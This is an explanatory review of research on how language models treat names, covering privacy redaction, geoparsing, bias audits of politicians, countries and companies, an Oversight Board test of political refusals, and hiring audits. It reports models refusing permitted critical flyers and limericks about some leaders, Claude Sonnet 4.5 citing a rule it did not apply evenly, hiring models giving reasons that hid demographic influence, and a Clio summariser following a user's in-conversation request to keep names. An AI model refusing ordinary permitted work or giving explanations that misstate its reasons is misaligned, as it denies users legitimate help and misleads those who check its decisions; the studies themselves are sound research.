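Even a model that recognises many names can fail to recognise one that looks like another word. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium, such as Albanir, a rare Brazilian name close to Albania, and Adomite, a surname close to the mineral adamite. They placed the names in two-sentence texts that could describe either a person or a thing. One text mentions finding "traces of Adomite" at a work site, where "the culprit" had spent a few days.

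Nearly all the models had a recall above 0.96 on two hundred popular American first names in these texts. On the ambiguous names, the recall of GPT-5 (released in 2025) fell to 0.72 overall, with 0.87 for names that resemble places but only 0.12 for those that resemble minerals. Flair, the older tagger, reached 0.83 overall, and smaller models such as GPT-5-mini did slightly better than Flair.

The type of error affects whether privacy software removes a name. The models tended to mistake a name like Versache for an organisation, so software that also masks organisations would still remove it. The models often left mineral-like names out of their answers, so no later step would remove them.

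The test may be too hard. When 204 volunteers classified names that the models often got wrong, they took only 66% of them for people, and 33% of the mineral-like ones. In "Traces of Adomite", the name does sound like a mineral. Pham and colleagues reply that privacy software has to cope with the worst case, and that a human reader would at least notice an unfamiliar name. That is reasonable for privacy, but the test is a limited measure of fairness. It identifies a risk to people with unusual names, wherever they come from. Resemblance to a mineral is not a demographic trait, and the researchers did not compare ethnic groups.

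They also tested the prompts behind Clio, a system in which Anthropic's Claude models summarise users' conversations so that staff can study trends without reading them. The prompt tells Claude to leave out names. In simulated conversations where a user asked for a paraphrase, 3.9% of the ambiguous names appeared in the summary. This rose to 18.2% when the user also asked to keep the name intact, even if it looked like a typo, because Claude treated that request as an instruction for the summariser. For common names the rate was 7.6% with or without the request, mostly because of names such as Austin and Virginia that are also places. These rates cover only the first stage of Clio, which later has Claude rate how identifying its material is. Most of the leaked names led to low privacy ratings, though about one in ten did not lower the rating at all.

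Newer models have closed much of the gap. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash reached a recall of 0.92 to 0.93 on the ambiguous names, the highest in the test. Software built on GPT-5 and its contemporaries may still be running, though, with the failures of those older models.

### From a place name to a point on the map

Many places share a name, so recognising a place name does not establish which place it refers to. *Geoparsing* means finding the place names in a text and matching each to coordinates. *A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation* (Gritta, Pilehvar and Collier, 2018) gives the example of a news item about a Springfield robber who escapes from Waldo County Jail and a police investigation in Maine. The first step extracts "Springfield", "Waldo County Jail" and "Maine". The second looks up each name in a *gazetteer*, a database of place names and coordinates, and chooses among the candidates.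 A common shortcut is to choose the most populous one, which for "Springfield" would be a city in another state. The other names in the text indicate that this Springfield is a small town in Maine, at 45.39° north and 68.13° west.

The population shortcut has a built-in bias towards large places, and language models can learn a similar one from their training text. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Foundation Models for Geospatial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives examples of ChatGPT and GPT-4 making mistakes about San Jose in Batangas, Philippines, a town that appears in far less text than San Jose, California.

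Some place names should not be mapped because they identify something associated with a place, not the place itself. "The Syrian Government", for example, identifies who acted, but the action may have taken place anywhere. In a sample of 200 news articles, Gritta and colleagues found that 47% of the place names were of this associated kind and the rest referred to an actual location.

By 2019 some systems did so well on standard tests that researchers asked whether geoparsing was essentially solved. Liu, Janowicz and colleagues (2022) objected in *Geoparsing* that those tests averaged over the whole world. They computed recall separately for each place in a collection of tweets, then compared each with its nearest neighbours to find clusters of high and low recall. With spaCy, the high-recall clusters were mostly in the US, the UK and Malaysia. The low-recall clusters included parts of South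 America, the Gulf and India, but also other parts of the US and the UK. More than half of all places had a recall of 0.1 or less. That figure is probably rough, since many places can only have appeared once or twice in about two thousand tweets.

Liu and colleagues' maps of the second step are harder to interpret. They measured how far each predicted location was from the true one and found only "cold spots", which by their own formula are clusters of small errors. Yet they took these as a sign of poor performance. Their results for places that share a name are clearer. For places called Springfield, the typical error of one leading system, CamCoder, had a standard deviation of 2,771 km, so it located some Springfields far better than others.

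This matters to relief agencies because they work mainly in countries that the older tools handled badly. In *Leave no Place Behind*, Belliardo, Kalimeri and Mejova (2023) further trained two standard taggers on humanitarian reports. One then found 55% fewer places in the US and about twice as many in Morocco. Nobody had checked those places by hand, so the shift could be a correction or a new bias.

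Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response*, tested language models on the same collection, using hand-checked answers. First, models marked the places in 467 English documents. Then a language model searched the GeoNames gazetteer, read the results and chose an entry. They compared this second step with an earlier rule-based method on 969 place names from 47 documents, and counted an answer as correct if it lay within 161 km (100 miles) of the true location.

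| Error rate | Asia | Africa | Americas | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place missed, spaCy medium | 28% | 25% | 11% | 6% |
| Place missed, GPT-5 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Wrong location, rule-based method | 43% | 34% | 44% | 58% |
| Wrong location, language model with gazetteer | 24% | 25% | 6% | 0% |

In the first step, the regional gap has almost gone. This may not be due only to GPT-5, since a version of spaCy trained on these documents missed only 3% to 4% of places outside Europe. The figures may slightly overstate the models' accuracy because of how the answer key was built. The researchers corrected earlier annotations by comparing them with the output of GPT-4o and then of spaCy, so the key would omit any place that both the annotators and these systems had overlooked.

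In the second step, the language model made fewer errors than the rules on every continent, but the gap between the best and worst continents stayed about the same (25 points against 24). The rules did worst in Europe, while the language model did worst in Africa and Asia, where it put about a quarter of places in the wrong location. These are the places that relief agencies most need to find. The European figure means little by itself, because fewer than 2% of the places in the full collection were in Europe. The rules had also done worst in rich countries, whereas the language model had an error rate of 25% in the poorest countries and 7% in the richest.

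Part of the remaining gap may come from the gazetteer, since a model cannot choose a village that GeoNames does not list. Other errors come from inferring more than the text states. The model matched "eastern South Sudan" to the state of Eastern Equatoria, when the answer key gave the whole country. The rule-based method made cruder mistakes, such as placing the "central Mediterranean" in the Philippines because GeoNames lists "central" as another name for the city of Davao.

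A limit of 161 km is also generous for this purpose. In a country as small as Lebanon, most wrong guesses within its borders would count as correct, even though they could send a convoy to the wrong town. Because Cafferata and colleagues expect experts to review the output, a missed place is more serious than a false one. A reviewer can spot and delete a false entry, but has no reason to look for a village missing from the list.

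## Changing only the name in a sentence

Software that screens the news for risky borrowers or unreliable governments has to find the names in a text and judge what the text says about them. A name-swap test checks whether that judgement depends on the name. The largest test of this kind is the 2026 audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, which produced about 1.9 billion data points and is the source of the Swedish and Algerian news items.

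### From a sentence to a bias score

The audit covers 984 politicians, 228 countries and territories, and 1,200 companies. The model performs four tasks for each group, one of which is always to judge the sentiment a sentence expresses towards its subject. For politicians, the other three tasks concern leadership, the motive behind a policy and ethical misconduct. For countries, the model also judges whether an action was credible, how urgent a humanitarian situation is and how serious a breach of international law is. For companies, the other three concern financial risk, product quality and regulatory violations.

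GPT-5.1 wrote about 1,000 templates for each task. For each template, the researchers gave the model a label, such as "not credible", and five random keywords. They asked for one sentence in a journalistic style that implied the label without stating it and mentioned no real place or event. In one template, X "hastily assembled a taskforce to oversee resource usage", but the team had little chance of changing anything before its mandate ran out. The intended label is "not credible" regardless of which name replaces X.

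The researchers then put every name into every template for its group and read off the probability that the model gave to each permitted label. Every label has a weight, and better labels have higher weights. Humanitarian urgency, for example, runs from 4 for "low" to 1 for "critical". The score for name e in sentence j is the expected weight:

s(e, j) = Σ w(k) × P(k | e, j)

where the sum runs over the labels k, w(k) is a label's weight and P(k | e, j) is its probability.

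Most of this score comes from the sentence, since a collapsed funding claim gets a low score for any country. To isolate the effect of the name, Elbouanani and colleagues standardise the score:

δ(e, j) = (s(e, j) − μ(j)) / σ(j)

Here μ(j) is the average score for sentence j over all the names in the group, and σ(j) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around that average. Two rounds of averaging give the final figures:

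Δ(e, T) = average of δ(e, j) over all sentences j in task T

Δ(e) = average of Δ(e, T) over the four tasks

In an invented example, "credible" counts as +1 and "not credible" as −1. A model gives a country 30% for "credible" and 70% for "not credible", so the country's score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.40. If the average over all countries is −0.60 and the spread is 0.10, the bias is (−0.40 + 0.60) / 0.10 = +2.0. This is a strong bias in the country's favour, but the predicted label is still "not credible", as it is for the average country. The audit's own weights of 2 and 1 would give a score of 1.30, an average of 1.20 and a spread of 0.05, so the bias would again be +2.0. With three or more labels, the choice of weights affects the result, because equally spaced weights assume that "critical" is as far from "high" as "moderate" is from "low".

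Standardising makes every score relative. The scores for any one sentence average zero, so a model that was equally likely to call every government dishonest would show no bias. Standardising also hides how far the probabilities moved. If the spread in the example were 0.001, a country only 0.002 above the average would also score +2.0. A country gets a high Δ by scoring above the others in sentence after sentence, even if only slightly. The final score is therefore good evidence of a consistent bias but weak evidence of how many decisions that bias would change.

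Elbouanani and colleagues ran the test on 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and Cohere. The newest, from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, date from April 2025. Commercial systems such as GPT and Gemini were too expensive to test at this scale. The team used English, Russian and Chinese, and four versions of the prompt. With so much data, even trivial gaps could be statistically significant, so they averaged each name's scores before comparing names.

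### Which names did better

| Groups compared | Average bias | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing to centrist politicians / right-wing and far-right politicians | 0.040 / −0.052 | 0.96 |
| Female politicians / male politicians | 0.075 / −0.019 | 0.99 |
| Western countries / Global South | 0.277 / −0.053 | 1.94 |
| Western companies / Global South companies | 0.045 / −0.023 | 0.60 |
| Retail companies / other companies | 0.054 / −0.006 | 0.52 |

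The first three effect sizes are large. But the averages for the groups of politicians differ by less than a tenth of the standard deviation of single-sentence scores, and d is high because most politicians within a group have similar scores. Gender and politics also overlap, since women make up 32% of the left-wing politicians in the sample but only 12% of the far-right ones. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that this overlap explains about a tenth of each gap, so the models seem to respond to both gender and politics.

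Some individual names score far from these averages. Among politicians, Jacinda Ardern has the highest score (+0.55), followed by Alexei Navalny (+0.50), while Donald Trump (−0.87) and Silvio Berlusconi (−0.63) have the lowest. Among countries, Sweden scores highest (+0.62), just ahead of Denmark, and North Korea (−1.26), the Gaza Strip (−1.01) and Syria (−0.91) score lowest. Among companies, Google has the highest score (+0.82) and Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, has the lowest (−0.59).

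The results also depend on the task. Far-right politicians score poorly when the model has to name the motive behind a policy (−0.131), because the model favours "populism" or "lobbying" over "public good". On leadership, they score slightly higher than everyone else. The ten highest leadership scores all belong to women, who make up only a fifth of the sample.

Israel's average score across the four tasks is about 0.005, which looks neutral but hides a large difference between tasks. Its mean score is +0.149 on credibility, humanitarian urgency and sentiment, but −0.427 on international law (d = 1.16). Every sentence in the legal task describes a breach, and the models choose between "ordinary breach" and "serious violation". The low score therefore means that the models lean towards treating the same offence as more serious when the sentence names Israel. The United States, China, Russia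 and the United Kingdom also score low on the legal task, while Ukraine and Taiwan score high, so the pattern is not simply one of rich countries against poor ones.

Financial companies show a similar split, scoring +0.103 for product quality and −0.139 for regulatory violations (d = 1.70), while agricultural companies show the reverse. European firms score high on quality, but the models judge their violations more harshly than those of African firms, which score low on quality and sentiment. The models prefer Western companies on average, but not on one of the four tasks. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that prominent companies attract both praise and scrutiny in the models' training text.

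### How often the label changes

Changing the name affects accuracy much less than the bias scores might suggest. Most names have an F1 close to the average, and the highest-scoring country, Indonesia, is only 0.004 above it. North Korea is 0.10 below average, and 0.16 below on the credibility task. Navalny's F1 is 0.03 below average, although the bias for his name is strongly positive. Positive bias also lowers accuracy, because a model that leans towards "credible" does better on sentences about credible acts and worse on the rest.

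Elbouanani and colleagues also replaced every name with the letter X, which made no significant difference to overall accuracy. A model's bias about a typical name therefore rarely changes the label it outputs. The exceptions are a few places that conflict-monitoring software would have to handle, such as North Korea, Syria, the Gaza Strip and Western Sahara. Their F1 scores were in the bottom quarter in more than 60% of the combinations tested.

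### Prejudice or knowledge

Elbouanani and colleagues argue that the North Korean government's record of keeping its word adds nothing, because the text already contains the answer. They are replying to the possible objection that the models are merely well informed, since that record is poor and a sensible analyst would take it into account.

The strength of this reply depends on how decisive the sentence is. If a sentence without a name makes "not credible" 99 times as likely as "credible", and a country's record justifies doubling those odds, the probability of "not credible" should rise from 99% to 99.5%. If the sentence favours "not credible" by only 2 to 1, the same knowledge should raise the probability from 67% to 80%. A reasonable prior therefore has much less effect when the evidence is strong. The published bias scores can't be used to distinguish these situations, because the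 formula divides every shift by the spread between countries, so even a half-point shift can produce a large score.

Average F1 for the credibility task is 0.87, which suggests that the sentences mostly settle the answer. It is lower for humanitarian urgency (0.45), leadership (0.47) and regulatory violations (0.38). Some of these errors may come from the models, but these tasks also require fine distinctions. For example, one sentence describes weeks of blocked aid, mass displacement and rapidly worsening conditions, and a careful human reader might hesitate between "high" and "critical". The answer key uses the label that GPT-5.1 was given before it wrote the sentence, and another reader might choose a different one.

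The reply is therefore convincing for credibility and weaker for the graded tasks. The strongest single piece of evidence is North Korea's drop of 0.16 on credibility, the task with the clearest sentences. The models still made more mistakes when this name appeared, and knowledge that makes a judgement less accurate is hard to defend as good background information.

Elbouanani and colleagues also compared how models treated pairs of politicians across all the sentences. The most similar pairs often shared a first name, such as Rafael Palacios and Rafael Aguilar or Brian Stanley and Brian Burston. These pairs were often more alike than members of the same party. The models presumably know little about such people and rely on the name itself. In their limitations section, the researchers acknowledge that their scores may mix stereotypes with something closer to world knowledge.

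### Whether the sentences are good enough

People who measure bias tend to distrust templates. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded the templates of earlier studies by hand, without changing their meaning, and measured the bias again. A bias measure fell by as much as 81% when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and rose by as much as 162% when the task was to predict a hidden word. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) reported consistent results with more models and more varied rewordings. The results of a study with only a few templates can therefore depend as much on their wording as on the model.

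Using 1,000 templates per task is a reasonable way to limit the effect of wording, since the quirks of single sentences tend to cancel out. The direction of the biases also stayed the same across all four prompt formats. But GPT-5.1 wrote every template, and averaging can't remove quirks that all the templates share. Elbouanani and colleagues concede that small changes, such as adding "may" or a more judgemental adjective, can still shift the scores.

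They also compared the synthetic sentences with real ones. They took about 2,700 news sentences, tweets, financial reports and fact-checked claims, removed the original names, and had GPT-5.1 edit out details that would fit only some of the replacement names. They then generated matching synthetic sentences for each collection and computed the bias towards every name in both versions. Across seven models, three languages and five sets of names, the correlations between the real and synthetic results ranged from 0.57 to 0.98, and 87 of the 105 were at least 0.80.

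This is good evidence that a name which does well in invented sentences also does well in real ones. However, the real texts were about politicians, parties, companies and news sources, so the comparison does not test the results for countries, which are the most striking in the audit. All the inputs are also short, and nobody knows whether a full article, with more evidence about its subject, would weaken or strengthen the effect of the name.

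Independent tests with other material support the direction of some findings. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) used thousands of motions that politicians had written for the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. Among other things, it tested whether a party's name affects a model's view of a motion, and found a clear bias against right-conservative parties. The models tested, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama3-8B, are about as old as the audit's. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), four models rated how far they agreed with a statement, and all four agreed less when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, showed the largest drop, 6.18%.

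### Real sentences about politicians

The audit grew out of an earlier study, *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification* (2025), in which Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from European newspapers. They dropped sentences that would become false or absurd with another name, such as one about Angela Merkel negotiating a coalition with Germany's Social Democrats, and wrote a male and a female version of each remaining sentence. They asked seven models, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative towards the person named, and collected nearly 25 million answers.

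This study ignored probabilities and looked only at the printed labels. For each sentence it computes the *entropy* of the labels, a measure of how mixed they are, and averages over the m sentences:

inconsistency = (1/m) × Σ H(i), with H(i) = −Σ p(k) × log p(k)

where p(k) is the share of names for which sentence i gets label k. If all 1,319 names get the same label, H is 0. If 90% get "positive" and 10% "neutral", H is 0.47 with logarithms to base 2. In the invented case with a bias of +2.0, where the label never changed, this measure would register nothing. That makes the finding more telling: labels changed with the name in all 42 combinations of model and language. Real news sentences are evidently ambiguous enough for a name to tip the answer.

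Entropy shows only that the labels vary, so the researchers also averaged the sentiment for each politician. Left-wing, centre-left and centrist politicians scored above average and right-wing and far-right ones below it, as in the later audit. The most extreme scores were mostly negative. Adolf Hitler scored −0.81, Marine Le Pen −0.28 and Donald Trump −0.23, while the highest score, for the anti-mafia judge Giovanni Falcone, was only +0.14. The scales differ, so Trump's −0.23 here and −0.87 in the audit are not comparable. Hitler's score also shows a weakness in requiring that names make no difference. A newspaper sentence that appears to praise Hitler is more likely to be ironic than one that praises Falcone, so a good reader would use the name as a clue.

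The 2025 study has a control that the audit lacks. For each politician, GPT-4 invented a person of the same gender, birth year and country, and the researchers reran the whole test with these names. The inconsistency fell and the gap between left and right largely disappeared, so most of the effect came from what the models had learned about the real politicians. The names alone still had a small effect. Invented women averaged +0.03 and invented men −0.01, and several Vladimirs were among the lowest scorers. Accuracy also rose slightly in most cases, so invented names are an easy precaution for anyone using a model to measure sentiment in the news. All seven models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

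### Refusing to criticise a leader

A model can also agree to write something about one leader but refuse to write it about another. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test of this on ten models from six companies in March 2026. The Board is an independent body, funded by Meta through a trust, that reviews Meta's decisions about what users may post. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The targets in each place were a named leader, an office, an institution and the government as a whole. The Board sent each model seven requests about each target, each one five times, from an address in Australia.

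Two of the requests were for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. A statistical model that allows for differences between models, places and targets estimates that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The estimate is rough because there were only ten places, with a plausible range of 2.8 to 27. For named leaders, the pattern appears in how many of five flyer requests the models refused.

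| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump (US) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles (UK) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric (Chile) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba (Japan) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te (Taiwan) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Recep Tayyip Erdoğan (Turkey) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman (Saudi Arabia) | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping (China) | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| King Vajiralongkorn (Thailand) | 5 | 4 | 5 |

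Not every model behaved like this. Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused a flyer or a limerick about anyone, and GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for both sets of places. Nor can speech laws be the whole explanation, because Taiwan, which protects free speech, had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. (The Board's separate table on Taiwan seems to have some rows swapped. Its Gemini figures average out to the rates that the text gives for DeepSeek, and the reverse.)

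The table, with Xi near the top and Trump at the bottom, is not a ranking of whom the models like, because models can refuse equally often for two groups and still favor one. In its opinion questions, the Board asked models whether a leader or institution was doing a good job, whether to support it and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. Models declined to answer 41% of the time for both sets of places, but they were more likely to recommend supporting the authorities in permissive places.

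Measures of refusal and sentiment can give opposite results for the same model. Llama 4 Maverick refused all five flyers against Xi and none against Trump, so a measure of refusal would rank Xi above Trump. But whenever it gave an opinion on supporting the authorities in a restrictive place, it advised against doing so, usually citing human rights, while it recommended supporting those in the US. A measure of sentiment based on these answers would reverse the ranking. Grok 4 Fast never refused, so it would appear even-handed on a measure of refusal, but its opinions were favourable 49% of the time for Taiwan and never for Turkey or Thailand.

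The two measures diverge because a model can refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with approval. It may treat protest in Thailand as dangerous for the user, or have learned from its training text that criticism of the Thai king is illegal. This caution can also affect answers to direct questions. Models were more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against the authorities in restrictive places, which the Oversight Board counts as a favourable answer. But 57% of these responses mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% for permissive places. The Board points out that the models' explanations are weak evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a flyer about Erdoğan, saying its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers about Trump.

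The methods also leave out different things. In the audit by Elbouanani and colleagues, the scoring counts only the permitted labels, so a model that would otherwise decline to answer still gets a sentiment score. The Board records refusals, but its figures for favourable opinions cover only the answers that models gave, so they depend mostly on the models that seldom refuse. For someone in Brisbane who wants a flyer about Xi, the refusal matters, and knowing that the model has a low opinion of him doesn't help. An analyst who uses a model to score news about China needs to know whether the scores are biased, which would never show up as a refusal.

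## Changing only the applicant's name in hiring decisions

When an employer screens applicants with a model, someone can miss out on an interview because the model's assessment changes with their name. Economists designed a test for this kind of bias in human employers, and most audits of hiring models adapt it.

### From paper résumés to prompts

In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. Employers might have noticed identical résumés, so the researchers usually sent four different ones to each advertisement, two stronger and two weaker. Within each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a Black-sounding name and the other a white-sounding name. The two sets of names therefore had equally good résumés on average, so only the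 names could explain a gap in the average response.

Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names, a difference of 3.20 percentage points and a ratio of 1.50. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White-sounding names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding ones.

The design is simpler with a model because it keeps no memory between requests, so researchers can submit the same résumé twice, identical apart from the name. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles that differed only in the name. They told the model to act as a hiring manager, gave it a job posting and one profile, and asked it to answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. In other audits, the model gives a score, a salary or a ranking of several candidates.

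Suppose a model screens 1,000 résumés, each once with a White name and once with a Black name, and selects 300 with White names and 240 with Black names (invented numbers). The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the difference is 6 points and the ratio is 24 / 30 = 0.80. With rates of 90% and 84%, the difference would still be 6 points, but the ratio would be 0.93. Studies of models mostly report the difference, which is hard to interpret without the overall rate. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points, more than the 1.6 points that Gao and colleagues cite from a large field experiment with human employers. But it selected about 91% of applicants, so the ratio was close to 1, at about 0.98.

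The difference also does not show how often the name changes the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo said yes only to the White name in 953 of the 24,024 pairs and only to the Black name in 443, which gives the difference of 2.12 points. For GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, the counts were 871 and 904. That gap of 0.14 points is not significant, yet the two names got different answers in 7% of the pairs. Some of these changes may be random, since models do not always give the same answer to the same prompt. But a model can treat two groups alike on average while names still decide the outcome for individual applicants.

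### Adding details of a real employer

Early audits suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove the gap. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this held in more realistic prompts. They varied the names and pronouns on 111 real résumés from information technology. Every prompt included one of four warnings against bias, from a brief legal reminder to several paragraphs on fair hiring, and the main results average over the four.

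With a short, plain prompt, four open models (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B and two sizes of Gemma-3) had racial gaps of about 2 points or less. Adding the name of a company such as Meta or General Motors, and the description of its culture from its careers page, raised Mistral's gap to 11 points, although the warnings had not changed. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points with the Meta text. Some prompts also said that more than 200 people had applied for ten interviews and that only about the top 10% should get one. The largest gaps reached 12 points on average and 15 with particular warnings. They always favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller.

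Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. When the commercial models had to give brief reasons before answering, the gap caused by the Meta text disappeared, but it returned when the researchers added the top-10% rule. The models' reasons gave no sign of bias. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's demographics, but none of its explanations mentioned race or gender. For example, it accepted Tamika Williams, saying her skills from government work were transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, giving as one reason that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

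Meta's text praises diversity, which could have pushed the models towards Black and female applicants. Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages, but the gaps stayed about the same size. Part of the explanation may be that the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of applicants under the plain prompt, compared with 40% to 83% under the realistic one. When a model accepts almost everyone, few applicants are close enough to the cut-off for a name to matter. A fair result in such a test is weak evidence that the model would be fair for an employer who can interview only one applicant in ten.

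In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on the same résumés. They looked for influences on the models' decisions that the models rarely gave as reasons. They found race and gender gaps of about 3 to 5 points, again in favour of Black and female applicants. This supports the direction of the earlier result but suggests that a 12-point gap is extreme.

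### Removing race and gender from the activations

A warning leaves the information about race inside the model. Karvonen and Marks also tried to neutralise it by editing the activations of the four open models. They first ran short invented scenarios about Black and White people through each model and averaged the activations for each group, layer by layer. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction that separates the groups. After rescaling it to a length of 1, they changed every activation as the model read a résumé:

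v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) × u

Here v is the activation, u is the direction, ⟨v, u⟩ is how far v lies along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If the groups average 2 and 6, then b is 4, and the edit moves every activation to 4 along this direction without changing the rest of the activation. The researchers did the same for gender, at every layer and every token.

The gaps fell below 1 point in most cases and never exceeded 2.5. The edit also worked on résumés that suggested race through membership of a college alumni network. Before the edit, the models favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. The researchers had not used colleges to find the direction, so the direction seems to capture something more general than names.

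After the edit, scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Gemma-3 12B also became more lenient, accepting 67% of applicants under the realistic prompt instead of 53.5%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias, but that cannot explain all of this 13.5-point rise. Even if the race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would have added only 12 points to the average. An employer would therefore have to reset the cut-off after the edit. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which companies that rent a commercial model do not have.

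### Salaries, job suggestions and caste surnames

Two audits from November 2026 looked beyond the interview decision and beyond American names. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six groups (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and versions of DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation. Each model did this once as an ordinary recruiter under time pressure and once as a senior expert with fairness training.

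The average salary estimate was higher for the male version in all ten combinations of model and role, by $756 to $2,715, or 0.98% to 2.82%. The senior role did not consistently narrow the gap. The first job suggested was also slightly more often managerial for men, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. Differences between racial groups varied much more. With the ordinary recruiter, 19 of 30 racial comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none for Llama.

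These versions differ in more than the name. The male résumés include words such as "decisive" and the female ones words such as "empathetic", because people often describe men and women in these ways. Keita and colleagues therefore took 300 résumés and swapped the names and the descriptive words separately. The table shows how much each raised the salary estimate when it was male instead of female. "Name" includes the title (Mr., Mrs. or Ms.) and pronouns, and an asterisk marks effects that are not significant.

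| Model | Name, ordinary recruiter | Wording, ordinary recruiter | Name, senior expert | Wording, senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | +1.03% | −0.19%* | +1.49% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +0.45%* | +1.51% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +1.99% | +1.68% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +0.47%* | +2.85% |

The wording had a significant effect in all eight cases, while the name had one in only four. Paying more for "technical lead" than for "people manager" is not clearly discrimination, because the phrases describe different strengths. The name column is therefore the better measure of bias, and it shows a smaller and less consistent effect than the headline figures do.

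Roy and colleagues tested caste as well as race, using four newer open models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They wrote résumés for 14 jobs in India, from software engineer to orthopaedic surgeon, and made weaker versions by removing required qualifications. They tried each résumé with 80 different Indian names and asked the models to score it from 0 to 100. Surnames linked to the Scheduled Castes and Tribes made no significant difference to the scores overall.

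Scores for individual names could still differ sharply. GPT-OSS-120B gave "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" 85 each for the same software résumé. With two qualifications removed, it gave Nadar, whose surname is in the Scheduled group, 55 and Duraisamy 78. For a legal job, Nemotron showed the opposite pattern, giving 78 to "Sneha Yadav", whose surname the researchers also class as reserved, and 55 to "Sneha Jha". Roy and colleagues picked out these pairs after seeing the results, and with so many names, jobs and models, some large gaps will occur by chance, so the pairs are evidence of unstable scoring rather than caste bias. In a parallel test with names common in the US, Nemotron showed 29 significant differences between groups and the other three models showed none. For the surgeon's résumé, Nemotron's median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

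### Why studies disagree about who is favoured

In October 2024 the University of Washington (2024) publicised a study by its researchers in which three models favoured White-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names only 11% of the time. Karvonen and Marks found the opposite eight months later, but with a different kind of model. According to Keita and colleagues, the Washington study used *embedding models*, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. The 85% figure also measures only how often White-associated names came out ahead, not the size of their lead.

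The age of the model seems to matter too, though it can't be the whole explanation. In the tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White and male applicants. All 13 later models either favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points, or showed no significant racial gap, and most favoured women. This apparent reversal between generations is based on a single older model, and results for GPT-3.5 differ between tests. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, JobFair, in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in all three industries tested.

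A popular explanation for the newer pattern is that developers overcorrect when they train models to avoid prejudice against women and minorities. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates, and suggested this cause without testing it. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) compared ten base models with their instruction-tuned versions, using profiles that stated race and gender outright. The later training made the advantages of female and Black candidates about five times as large.

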